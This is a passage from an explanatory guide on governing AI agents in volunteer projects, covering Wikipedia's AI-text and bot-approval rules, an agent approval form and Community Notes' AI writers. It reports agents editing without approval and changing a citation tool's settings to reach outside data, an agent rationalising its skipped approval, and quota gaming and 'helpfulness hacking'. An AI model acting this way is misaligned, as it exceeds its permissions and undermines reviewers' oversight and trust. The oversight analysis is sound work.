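Text from language models is a harder case, because an editor can produce a plausible article in a minute and a reviewer may need an hour to check it. An earlier version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing with large language models barred people only from generating new articles from scratch, and left open whether they could use a model to rewrite half of an existing one. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, volunteer editors accepted a replacement on March 20, 2026, after months in which reports about AI-generated text overwhelmed them.

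The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes slightly later wording that narrows "refinements" to "basic copyedits".

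The exceptions make sense if the aim is to allow work that people can easily check. Editors know what they meant in their own paragraphs, so they can quickly see whether a suggested change alters the meaning. A reviewer who reads both languages can compare a translation with the original. To check an article generated from scratch, someone has to open every source and see whether it supports the sentence citing it. The guideline warns that even when copyediting, a model may change a sentence's meaning so that its sources no longer support it.

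Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, also had agents in mind. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Lebleu's worry that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person could, even one using a language model. Other editors gave different reasons. Hannah Clover liked having a simple official rule, while an editor known as Barkeep49 said Wikipedians care that people write the content. David Lovett, another veteran, thought the rule wasn't strict enough.

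Published accounts of the vote vary. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives 40 to 2, citing 404 Media, and Adair reports overwhelming support in a discussion of more than 40 editors. These accounts are compatible, since 40 and 2 make 42. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives no count. The best source for an exact figure is the closed discussion on Wikipedia. Wikipedia editors are supposed to settle such discussions by weighing arguments as well as counting supporters.

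German Wikipedia went further a month earlier, in a much larger and more divided vote. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that 208 editors supported a ban and 108 opposed it. The ban covers text created or edited by a language model, both in articles and on discussion pages, but is less strict about translation and research. Repeat offenders can permanently lose the right to edit.

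Both bans are difficult to enforce. Some people naturally write like a language model, so the English guideline requires editors to have more evidence than style before imposing sanctions, and to consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's core content policies. Editors can spot careless users by the invented references they leave behind, but may never catch someone who checks every generated sentence against its source. The rule may still help reviewers, because they can cite it instead of explaining each time why generated text is a problem.

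### Why projects keep beginner tasks for people

Many open-source projects label a few easy tasks for newcomers. A maintainer could often do one of these tasks in less time than it takes to explain it, but projects leave them for newcomers in the hope that some will return and eventually review other people's work.

Suppose a project loses two of its 20 reviewers each year, and one newcomer in 50 eventually becomes a reviewer. To replace those two reviewers, the project needs 100 newcomers a year to find a suitable first task. An agent could finish 100 such tasks in an afternoon, and nobody would notice a problem until the project ran short of reviewers years later.

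LLVM later adopted a policy that forbids using AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue", which are seldom urgent and exist so that newcomers can learn the code. The pull request that Shambaugh closed at Matplotlib was for this kind of task.

The best-known evidence on losing newcomers comes from Wikipedia. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues investigated why the number of active editors on English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. They judged samples of newcomers' first edits by hand to separate people who were trying to help from vandals. The quality of newcomers had changed little while retention fell, so it could not explain the decline. But well-meaning newcomers had become more likely to have their edits rejected, and those with rejected edits were less likely to stay. They identified automated and semi-automated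 tools for rejecting edits as one of the key causes, along with stricter quality control generally. They also found that the site's written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

This was an observational study, and newcomers whose edits were rejected may have differed from other newcomers in ways the researchers did not measure. It also examined machines rejecting beginners' work, rather than doing that work before beginners could. It therefore supports caution about automated rejection more strongly than it supports reserving tasks for people. In the vandalism example, the 95 good edits removed by mistake would matter more if most came from first-time contributors. Having a person check only newcomers' rejected edits might prevent much of that harm with fairly little work.

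Citizen science offers more direct evidence about easy work. In *Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (2013), Raddick, Bracey and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 volunteers and found that their main motive was to contribute to scientific research. If volunteers cared only about that, they should welcome a machine that spared them useless images.

Volunteers for Snapshot Serengeti identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, but many of the photographs contain no animal. Bowyer, Maidel and colleagues found that volunteers tended to contribute more when they saw more of these blank images (*This Image Intentionally Left Blank*, 2015). Perhaps finding an animal is more exciting after a run of blanks. Blank images are also quick and easy to classify, which may be pleasant at the end of a working day.

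Volunteers can classify fewer images and still do more useful work. Suppose a volunteer classifies 100 images, 70 of them blank, and so identifies 30 animals. If a machine removes the blanks and the volunteer classifies only 50 images, they identify 50 animals. Removing blanks helps the research in the short run, but if the harder work drives volunteers away after a week, the project may end up with fewer identified animals. Research teams could test this by leaving some blanks in for a random group of volunteers and comparing how much useful work each group does over several months.

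### Whether reserving tasks wastes capacity

Reserving tasks for people has drawbacks that supporters sometimes ignore. An easy bug left for a beginner may annoy thousands of users for months when an agent could have fixed it the same night. Volunteers may also feel insulted if a project reserves work only to keep them busy. In research or relief projects, the people who benefit may care very little who does the work.

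This objection is decisive for urgent tasks. The flood-relief network should not leave someone without insulin so that a new volunteer can practise sorting requests. The objection is also convincing for dull maintenance, such as removing obsolete links, which Addbot did. People learn little from this work after the first few dozen links, and few would miss doing the rest.

The case against reserving tasks for people is much weaker when the tasks are few and can wait. A software project with 400 open issues could keep 20 for newcomers and offer agents the other 380. If reviewers are the bottleneck, letting agents take those 20 as well would lengthen the review queue without getting more work accepted. The project can also limit the delay by opening a reserved task to agents if nobody has taken it after 30 days.

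Reserving tasks for newcomers requires someone to answer their questions and review their work. A project with nobody free to do this will probably lose the newcomers anyway. Coordinators can count how many newcomers finish a reserved task and how many contribute again within, say, three months. If a year of these counts shows that hardly any return, the project has little reason to keep those tasks from agents.

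## Approving an agent before it starts

After a project decides that agents may do a task, someone still has to decide whether a particular agent may do it. Other projects can borrow much of Wikipedia's procedure for approving bots, though it suits bots that do one fixed task better than it suits AI agents.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

As of May 2024, an operator who followed Wikipedia's bot policy went through these steps:

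1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, so that anyone can see that its edits are automated.
2. The bot's user page prominently identifies the operator, who must answer questions about the bot promptly and civilly.
3. The operator files a request stating precisely what the bot will do, whether a person assists it, when it will run and how fast.
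4. The request links to discussions in which the community agreed to the task.
5. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes. If problems arise, the group can extend the trial.
6. Other editors comment on the request and the trial, and the group approves or declines it.
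7. If the operator later wants the bot to do a completely new task, they usually have to file another request.

The group also considers the operator, who should be an editor in good standing with experience in the kind of task they want to automate. Agreement from a few people on a quiet discussion page may not be enough, because such agreements have often led to controversy once more editors heard about them. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks.

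Approval also makes a bot's edits less visible. Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides edits by approved bots by default, so fewer people are likely to notice a mistake after the trial than during it.

By custom, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless its approval allows more. That is still 1,200 edits an hour, which would take a person ten hours to review at 30 seconds each. So under the policy, operators should also run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary.

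The operator must repair any damage that a malfunctioning bot causes. This duty does little good if the operator is on holiday or doesn't know how to reverse the changes. Before approving a bot, a project could ask its operator to undo ten of the trial edits while a coordinator watches.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) still described bots as allowed to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves. The March 2026 guideline on AI-generated text is separate from this requirement.

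### OpenStreetMap's lighter process

OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, relies more on discussion. Its code of conduct for automated edits asks people to document their plans, discuss them beforehand with the mappers they would affect, and label the resulting changes as automated. The code also covers people who use an editing program to find and replace many entries at once. OpenStreetMap has no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group to supervise a trial, but other mappers can reverse edits that nobody discussed.

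Suppose someone wants to correct the spelling of a shop's name in 3,000 places. Local mappers may know that 40 of the shops are unrelated businesses that spell it differently. A discussion lets them point this out without a committee, but only if they see it. In a region with few active mappers, a lack of objections may just mean that nobody read the proposal.

This process works best when people can reverse mistakes before they do much harm. A boat crew sent to the wrong street can't recover the hour it lost, so the flood-relief network should follow Wikipedia's stricter approach for its matching agent, which proposes a team for each request.

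### What approval of a fixed task assumes

One Wikipedia editor compared a bot's approval to a driving licence, which lets people drive but doesn't allow them to speed. The comparison fits an AI agent less well, because its operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the approval.

Approval after a trial relies on the software continuing to behave as it did during the trial. This is a reasonable expectation for a bot that repairs redirects with fixed rules, since the same input will produce the same edit next month. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the tools it can use, and the operator can change any of these without changing the account's name. The model's supplier may also update it without any action by the operator. The Wikipedian reports that an editor investigating the unapproved agent TomWikiAssist found evidence that its operator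 had changed its code between two incidents in March 2026.

Approval also depends on the task description covering everything the software might do. A redirect bot can do little else, but an agent with a web browser may try methods that nobody considered. The Wikimedia Foundation found that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made edits without anyone seeking approval. Almost all the edits were tests in areas meant for experiments, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other websites.

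The same agents made millions of automated requests for data, and their queries to one service may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. English Wikipedia requires approval for bots that take logged actions, such as editing pages or uploading files. A bot that only reads pages doesn't need approval, but its operator must avoid unnecessary requests and mass downloads. A project approving an agent should therefore limit what it may read as well as what it may change.

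Wikipedia's approval process depends on operators applying. If one doesn't, an agent that edits at a person's pace may escape notice, even though some editors thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered such agents. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that TomWikiAssist told editors it had not applied for approval and called this a plausible reading of the rules. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit websites to identify. Until they do, an approval process will mostly reach operators who are willing to follow it.

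Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, reaffirmed in its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) that it should ban agent software that could theoretically "wander", because earlier agents had caused trouble for their administrators. A ban avoids having to predict what a flexible agent will do, but it also excludes agents that would have caused no trouble. A project can get some of the same protection by limiting an agent's access. If the matching agent's account can't send messages to crews, a change in its instructions won't let it dispatch a boat.

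### Changes that should trigger a new trial

Under Wikipedia's policy, small changes to a bot are unlikely to be a problem, while larger ones need some discussion. With an AI agent, it is harder to tell which changes are small. If the operator adds "prefer the nearest team" to the matching agent's instructions, the agent may start proposing nearby teams that have no boat. Projects should decide whether a change needs discussion based on what it could affect, however short it is.

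| Change | What the project should do |
|---|---|
| The operator corrects a spelling mistake in a fixed message | Record the change |
| The agent gets a new model or a new version of its model | Rerun saved cases, then supervise the agent for a day |
| New instructions affect how the agent chooses between options | Rerun saved cases, then supervise the agent for a day |
| The agent gets a new tool, more data or permission to take another kind of action | Require a new application and a full trial |
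| The agent will start acting without a person's acceptance | Require a new application and a full trial |
| The agent starts receiving a different kind of case, such as requests in another language | Run a trial on those cases |
| Another operator takes over | Check that the new operator can stop the agent and repair its mistakes |

Repeating a full trial after every model update would take a lot of volunteers' time, but saved cases reduce the work. If people have already judged the agent's answers to 300 requests and the new version changes only 12 of those answers, a coordinator needs to read just those 12. The project should keep some cases private, because otherwise an operator might adjust the agent until it passes the test without making it better at the task.

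Suppliers sometimes update the model without the operator knowing. Rerunning the saved cases once a week would reveal many of these changes, although an agent's answers may also vary slightly when nothing has changed.

### A governance file for software projects

An open-source project may receive changes from hundreds of agents that belong to strangers. It can't give each agent a trial, but it can set conditions for each contribution. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting these conditions in an Agent Governance Manifest, a set of rules that the project stores with its code in a form that both people and agents can read.

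The manifest gives each part of the project a risk level. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests and less important settings are medium risk, and the program's core logic is high risk. The critical level includes login code, security settings and the list of outside software the program needs.

A contributor's agent reads the manifest, identifies the risk level and drafts a package of evidence, such as test results, known limitations and a note of anything missing. For riskier changes, the project can require the contributor to confirm that they have inspected the package and accept responsibility for it. A maintainer then checks the package against the project's rules and decides what to do with the change. Contributors don't have to reveal their prompts or the agent's reasoning.

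An agent would need to provide very little to correct a typo in the manual, but it would need stronger evidence and a person's confirmation to change how users log in. These requirements stay the same if the agent's model changes or if the agent works at a human pace. However, the manifest can't stop an agent from breaking the rules or a contributor from inventing test results. For projects that need stronger guarantees, Gao and colleagues recommend additional controls, such as tests that must pass before the project accepts a change.

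The researchers examined 50 GitHub projects in June 2026 to see what arrangements they already had. Twenty-nine had instruction files for agents, which mostly explained how to work on the code. Only five had any rules for classifying contributions by risk, and two asked for particular evidence with AI-assisted or high-risk changes. None had a project-wide arrangement that combined risk levels, evidence, human responsibility and review points. The researchers chose the projects to cover different types, so these figures aren't estimates for open source as a whole.

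They then ran two small tests. In the first, 15 people used their own AI tools to review five sample changes each, some with ordinary materials and some with materials based on the manifest. The reviews gave the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest materials and 15 of 37 without them. But the manifest materials included a risk summary, while the ordinary materials left out the project's risk levels. This is good evidence that reviewers will use risk information if they have it, but little evidence that they will find more faults in the code.

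In the second test, another 15 people and their agents prepared 45 evidence packages. All 45 had the correct risk level and review status, and 41 also passed a strict format check. The only fields that changed between the draft and final versions were those that recorded the person's confirmation and marked the package as final. The drafts may have needed no other changes, or people may have confirmed them without reading them, so we can't tell from this test whether confirmation catches mistakes.

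Gao and colleagues did not try the manifest in a live project or measure whether it saves maintainers time, whether contributors would comply with it over the long term, or whether communities would accept it. They warn that broad or vague evidence requirements could become a burden. A small project could start with half a page that lists its riskiest files and the evidence required for changes to them, then add more only if reviewers find it useful.

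### A completed approval form

The flood-relief network could test its matching agent in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes a team for each request for three days, but nobody acts on the proposals and coordinators assign teams as usual. Wikipedia's policy suggests a similar dry run for bots that will have administrator powers. In the second, other coordinators compare the agent's choices with the real assignments, without knowing which is which. They check all 300 life-threatening requests from those days and a random 300 of the others. At two minutes per request, this takes 20 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes a day for each of four coordinators over three days.

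For the next four days, coordinators in one district use the agent's proposals. Another coordinator rechecks 100 of the accepted proposals to see whether the district's coordinators are still checking carefully.

The form counts a proposal as dangerous if it sends a team that could not reach or help the person in time. To pass, the agent must make no dangerous proposals for the 300 life-threatening requests. An agent that made them 1% of the time would still pass this part of the trial about one time in 20, and could then make about one dangerous proposal a day. The approval therefore requires a coordinator to accept each proposal before any team receives it. If the coordinators' own assignments include more dangerous choices than the agent's, the network should reconsider a pass mark of zero, since it might reject an agent that does better than people.

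Wikipedia's approvals expire if the bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years. A relief network should use a much shorter period, because roads, crews and the agent's model could all change within weeks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and account | Matching agent, using the account "TeamMatchBot" |
| Task | Propose one team for each request that the sorting agent or a coordinator has marked as ready |
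| Permitted actions | Write a proposal and a short reason in the request's record |
| Prohibited actions | Dispatch teams, contact anyone, change a request's urgency or close a request |
| Human decision | A coordinator accepts or changes each proposal before a team receives it |
| Data the agent may read | Each request's location, urgency, number of people and equipment needs; each team's location, skills, vehicles and shift times |
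| Data the agent may not read | Names, phone numbers, and any request with a confidential address, which a coordinator handles by hand |
| Community agreement | Coordinators and team leaders discussed the task on 1 March and agreed to a trial |
| Trial length | Seven days: 3–5 March with nobody acting on the proposals, then 6–9 March in the eastern district |
| Pass mark | No dangerous proposals among 300 life-threatening requests; no more than 15 of 300 other proposals needing a change; no dangerous proposals among 100 accepted ones |
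| Trial result | 0 of 300, 11 of 300 and 0 of 100: passed |
| Operators on call | Marta Kowal, 07:00–19:00; Idris Bell, 19:00–07:00; both must answer within ten minutes |
| Repair duty | After a fault, the operator on call lists every affected request and helps coordinators reassign teams |
| New trial needed | After any change to the model, selection instructions, tools, data access or type of request |
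| Decision | Approved for all districts on 10 March by Helen Osei, coordinator |
| Expiry date | 7 April |

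## Limiting how much agents submit

An approved agent can still cause trouble by doing too much of what it is allowed to do. The flood-relief network's matching agent makes one proposal per request, so the number of requests limits how much it submits. An agent that chooses its own tasks can submit more reasonable work than anyone has time to read. A fixed speed limit, like Wikipedia's for bots, doesn't adjust to how many reviewers are free that week.

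Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, lets AI writers propose notes and sets each one's daily limit based on how volunteers judged its earlier notes. X publishes the data and the scoring code, so outsiders can check much of what it reports.

### How ratings decide which notes appear

Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then uses what it calls a bridging algorithm to find the notes that raters on different political sides agree on. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which in words is:

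predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates these quantities from everyone's past ratings, and a note generally appears under the post if its score reaches 0.4.

Suppose the overall average and each rater's generosity add up to 0.5, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Everyone at −1 rates a note helpful (1) and everyone at +1 rates it not helpful (0). A slant of −0.5 explains both results, so the note scores 0. The score stays at 0 even if 90 of its 100 raters are at −1, which makes 90% of the ratings favourable. If both sides rate another note helpful, slant can't explain the agreement, so that note scores 0.5 and appears.

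The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. In practice, an undecided note needs about ten ratings to appear and about five to be judged not helpful.

### Why AI writers may not rate

On Community Notes, AI writers may propose notes, but only people may rate them. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on the program at X, argued that the public trusts it because of who judges the notes, regardless of who drafts them. The restriction is also practical, because an AI rater and an AI writer built on the same model would be prone to the same errors, and an operator who enrolled both could rate their own notes.

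They did think AI could help raters, for instance by having one model argue against a note and another argue for it before a volunteer decides. That might save time, but volunteers would then depend on models for the arguments they heard.

When only humans rate notes, volunteers' attention limits the whole system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and their team runs both the system and its largest AI writer.

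### The entry test, labels and feeds

A new AI writer first submits test notes, which volunteers don't rate. Software checks the latest 50:

- At least 48 must have working links.
- At least 49 must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model predicts how helpful people would find each note, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. The test compares these scores with those of notes that volunteers had found helpful. At least 15 of the 50 must score above the bottom fifth of those notes, and no more than 15 may score below the bottom twentieth.

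This takes none of the volunteers' time, but it tests only a note's form. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the note. Few operators failed on quality, either. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed the helpfulness check, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts were still active.

Once a writer passes, volunteers can see its notes, and purple text on the rating form identifies them as AI-generated. The label may affect how people rate the notes, but none of the studies below compares the same note with and without it. The public data also identify AI accounts, so researchers can study them separately.

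AI writers can write only about posts that users have flagged. They choose from feeds of these posts, and writers with better results get access to larger feeds.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post | Requirement |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | Pass the entry test |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% rated not helpful |
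| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | The same as for Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | The same, plus at least 100 more helpful than not-helpful notes in 90 days |

Posts in the small feed are the safest choices because each has several requests for a note. A post can enter the largest feed on much weaker evidence, such as one user asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true. A writer using the largest feed can respond hours earlier but must reject far more posts that need no correction.

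### The daily quota

The quota depends mainly on a writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all counted notes

Suppose volunteers find 15 of a writer's notes helpful and 5 not helpful, and leave 80 undecided. The hit rate is (15 − 5) / 100, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If they instead find 22 helpful and 2 not helpful, and leave 76 undecided, the hit rate is 20%, which allows 500.

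| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Because the quota rises so steeply, an AI writer can gain by submitting fewer notes. If the first writer could recognise 50 of its 80 undecided notes in advance and hold them back, its hit rate would go from 10/100 to 10/50, and its quota from 50 to 500. Most people don't meet this standard. Human notes average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%, which would give an AI writer roughly the minimum quota of five notes a day.

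Other rules handle sudden changes. Writers with fewer than 20 notes may submit ten a day. If three of a writer's last five verdicts were "not helpful", its quota drops to five, and if eight of the last ten were, it drops to two. A quota also can't normally exceed five times the writer's average daily output over the past 30 days, so a writer averaging 30 notes a day may submit at most 150, however good its record.

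The system has two gaps that other projects should notice. Quotas apply to each account, and one operator may have several. They also don't limit the total across all accounts. Six accounts with the top quota could submit 3,000 notes a day, more than the roughly 2,770 a day that people and AI writers together submitted in February 2026.

A shortage of raters might not lower the quotas. The main calculation covers the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. But if volunteers fell behind, the calculation would also leave out the notes they hadn't reached. A second calculation covers the last 100 notes without this exclusion, but the algorithm uses whichever result is higher.

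### Deleting weak notes to save ratings

The Community Writer, the largest AI writer, does most of its filtering before volunteers see anything. In June 2026 it found 682,889 posts in the XXL feed, drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, or about one in 76 of the posts it found. Its notes were displayed on 946 of those posts.

It also withdraws notes after submitting them. Once a note has three ratings, a program checks it every minute and predicts whether the note will ever appear, based on the number of each kind of rating, the reasons raters gave and the raters' viewpoints. If the program predicts failure with very high confidence, it deletes the note after three or four ratings. Otherwise it waits for at least five. Volunteers no longer see a note once it is deleted.

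Suppose 100 weak notes would each have collected 20 ratings. Deleting them after five saves 1,500 ratings, or 37.5 hours at a minute and a half per rating. It also removes some notes whose ratings would have improved, because so few ratings are weak evidence of a note's quality.

Deleting notes can also raise a writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the total, but the formula doesn't subtract it as not helpful if the writer deletes it before a verdict. If the writer with 15 helpful and 5 not-helpful notes had deleted those five before their verdicts, its hit rate would have been 15% instead of 10%, and its quota 200 instead of 50. The higher quota is a fair reward for saving volunteers' time. But when writers can delete notes this way, a low rate of "not helpful" verdicts is weak evidence that a writer submits few poor notes, so Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low quality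 in their comparison.

### The results for June 2026

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received 22% of ratings. By these figures, it produced nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as the other writers did.

The R Street Institute reached a similar result from seven months of earlier data. AI notes received 304 ratings for every note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes.

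Both comparisons probably overstate how much volunteer time AI writers save. Volunteers choose what to rate, and a note on a heated political argument may attract hundreds of ratings from people who would not have rated other notes instead. The Community Writer also picks posts where it predicts agreement, while people write about whatever they like.

Another reason for caution is that the authors' team set the rules that its own writer then did well under. They say the writer has no access beyond what outside developers get, and they have released its code. The shares of notes and ratings should be fairly easy to check against the public data, but the authors' explanations for those shares deserve more scepticism.

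### Why raw success rates disagree

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. R Street found the opposite when it analyzed 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes. In that sample, X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

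The two studies covered different AI writers and different sets of human notes. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had flagged and that the AI writer in their study had chosen. R Street compared AI notes, all on flagged posts, with all human notes, including those on obscure posts and those arguing that a post needed no correction.

Suppose people write 100 notes on flagged posts, of which 18 are displayed, and 900 notes on other posts, of which 72 are displayed. Their overall display rate is 9%. If an AI writes 100 notes on the flagged posts and 13 are displayed, its 13% rate looks better than people's overall rate, even though it is worse than their 18% rate on the same posts.

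Li and Bakker's raw figures also have a problem. Their AI writer could write a note only after users flagged a post, so on posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

They tried to correct for this by using only people who had rated every note on a post. Among those raters, AI notes scored an average of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have appeared was not. In another comparison, the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

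So people probably liked the notes from Bakker and Li's writer a little more than human notes on the same posts, a much weaker result than R Street's headline figures suggest. Bakker and Li had also written their earlier paper with X staff, although they did consider evidence that made their writer look worse.

By June 2026, timing had begun to favour AI. When the Community Writer and someone else both had notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. If earlier notes get more ratings, some of the Community Writer's success comes from speed.

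Both outside studies found that raters called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Over seven months, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

### Whether AI notes add to human work

Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive". Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI writer. They take the 42% to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But the 42% could also include posts where the AI note displaced one that a volunteer would have written later.

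The growth in the total is better evidence. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, and 20 September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, then for every 100 notes displayed per day before AI writers joined, all written by people, 186 were now displayed, and people wrote at most 89 of them. On that assumption, people had fewer notes displayed than before, but AI writers added far more than were lost.

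R Street found no sign that AI writers were displacing people, because people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. The lowest figure was for March 2026, but the data covered only part of that month and the daily rate had barely changed. However, R Street's data end before AI writers became dominant. The news site Indicator put the AI share of displayed notes at about 11% in December and 18% in early January. It reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. The number of notes people write can also stay steady while some volunteers leave, if those who remain write more.

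There is good evidence that the program was getting worse at keeping volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025; later updated with data to June 2026) tracked how many new authors were still writing a year later. The share was 46% for those who joined in the first half of 2023, then 40%, 34% and 31% for the next three half-years.

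AI writers can't have started this decline. They arrived in September 2025, when most of it had already happened. The share of notes that X displayed had also fallen, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, as Indicator reported before AI notes became common. (Mantzarlis writes for Indicator, so it and the paper are not independent sources.)

AI writers could still make the decline worse. If they take up raters' attention, fewer human notes may appear, and people whose notes never appear may give up. To test whether people do give up for this reason, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above 0.4 with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes should have been about equally good, so any difference in what the authors did next would probably come from having a note displayed.

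Authors with a displayed note were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write another. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.3 points less likely to 23.5 points more likely, so the effect may be large, small or absent. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive effect of 5%, which the update no longer supports. When a fault in May 2025 stopped all notes from appearing, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, which suggests that display matters to some people.

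An alternative explanation is that users can now ask Grok about a post and get an answer at once. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research that found less engagement with Community Notes after Grok arrived. The decline also varied by language. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% overall in 2025, but the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%.

Favorable opinions from people close to the program don't show whether AI notes discourage volunteers, since the notes could be useful and still have that effect. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, based on interviews with 29 fact checkers, found that they saw AI writers as a useful complement to professional work.

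To test whether AI writers displace human notes, X could randomly choose some flagged posts and keep AI writers away from them for a day. Suppose people got notes displayed on 50 of every 1,000 of these posts, but on only 30 of every 1,000 flagged posts left open to AI writers. AI writers would then be displacing 20 human notes per 1,000 posts, and X could compare that loss with the number of notes AI writers added. This should be feasible, because the Community Writer already randomizes when it may submit a second note on a post.

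That experiment would measure displaced notes but not whether volunteers leave for good. To measure that, X could show AI notes to some new volunteers much less often than to others and count how many in each group still write or rate notes six months later. Without experiments, researchers could check whether participation falls most in the languages and topics where AI writers become common, and whether it falls only after the AI writers arrive. This would make it harder to rule out Grok's effect, since Grok may be most popular in the same languages and topics.

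X is also trying collaborative notes, in which a model drafts the text after someone flags a post, and human contributors rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines these notes. Collaborative notes may give volunteers more to do than approve or reject finished work, but they will also make it harder to count human and AI notes separately.

### Training agents to win approval

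The Community Writer learns from raters at nearly every stage. X trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful, and other models predict which posts and drafts will win approval. This makes it efficient, but raters may approve drafts that are inaccurate.

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that models trained this way might learn "helpfulness hacking", or writing notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. The outside studies are a reason to take this seriously. In R Street's data, 31.9% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes marked them as incorrect, against 31.6% for human notes. AI notes did better mainly on tone, with far fewer complaints about opinion and bias. Li and Bakker found much the same pattern, along with more praise for the AI notes' sources. So the AI notes' advantage seems to come from how they are written and sourced, and there is no clear sign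 that they are more often right. However, raters' complaints are a poor substitute for fact-checking, and none of these studies had experts check the AI notes' facts.

If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, training an agent on their ratings won't discourage that mistake. The agent and its human reviewers then share the same error.

Training for approval also affects which posts get a note. In the XXL feed, the model that picks promising posts kept only about three quarters of those on which a human-written note had been displayed. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study that found raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to check. An agent that learns from ratings will therefore tend to avoid such claims, including some that may most need an answer. AI writers do still address some controversial topics. R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of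 AI-written notes on politics, compared with only 5.7% of those written by people.

The notes may also become more alike, because a model rewarded for approval will tend to keep using a style that raters approve. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty as well. A simpler safeguard is to have people who know the subject check 100 displayed notes a month against their sources, without seeing the ratings. If approved notes are wrong more often over time, the writers are learning to please raters at the expense of accuracy.

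### What a small project can copy

Few volunteer projects have the data or staff to run a system like X's, but three of its ideas work on a small scale with some changes.

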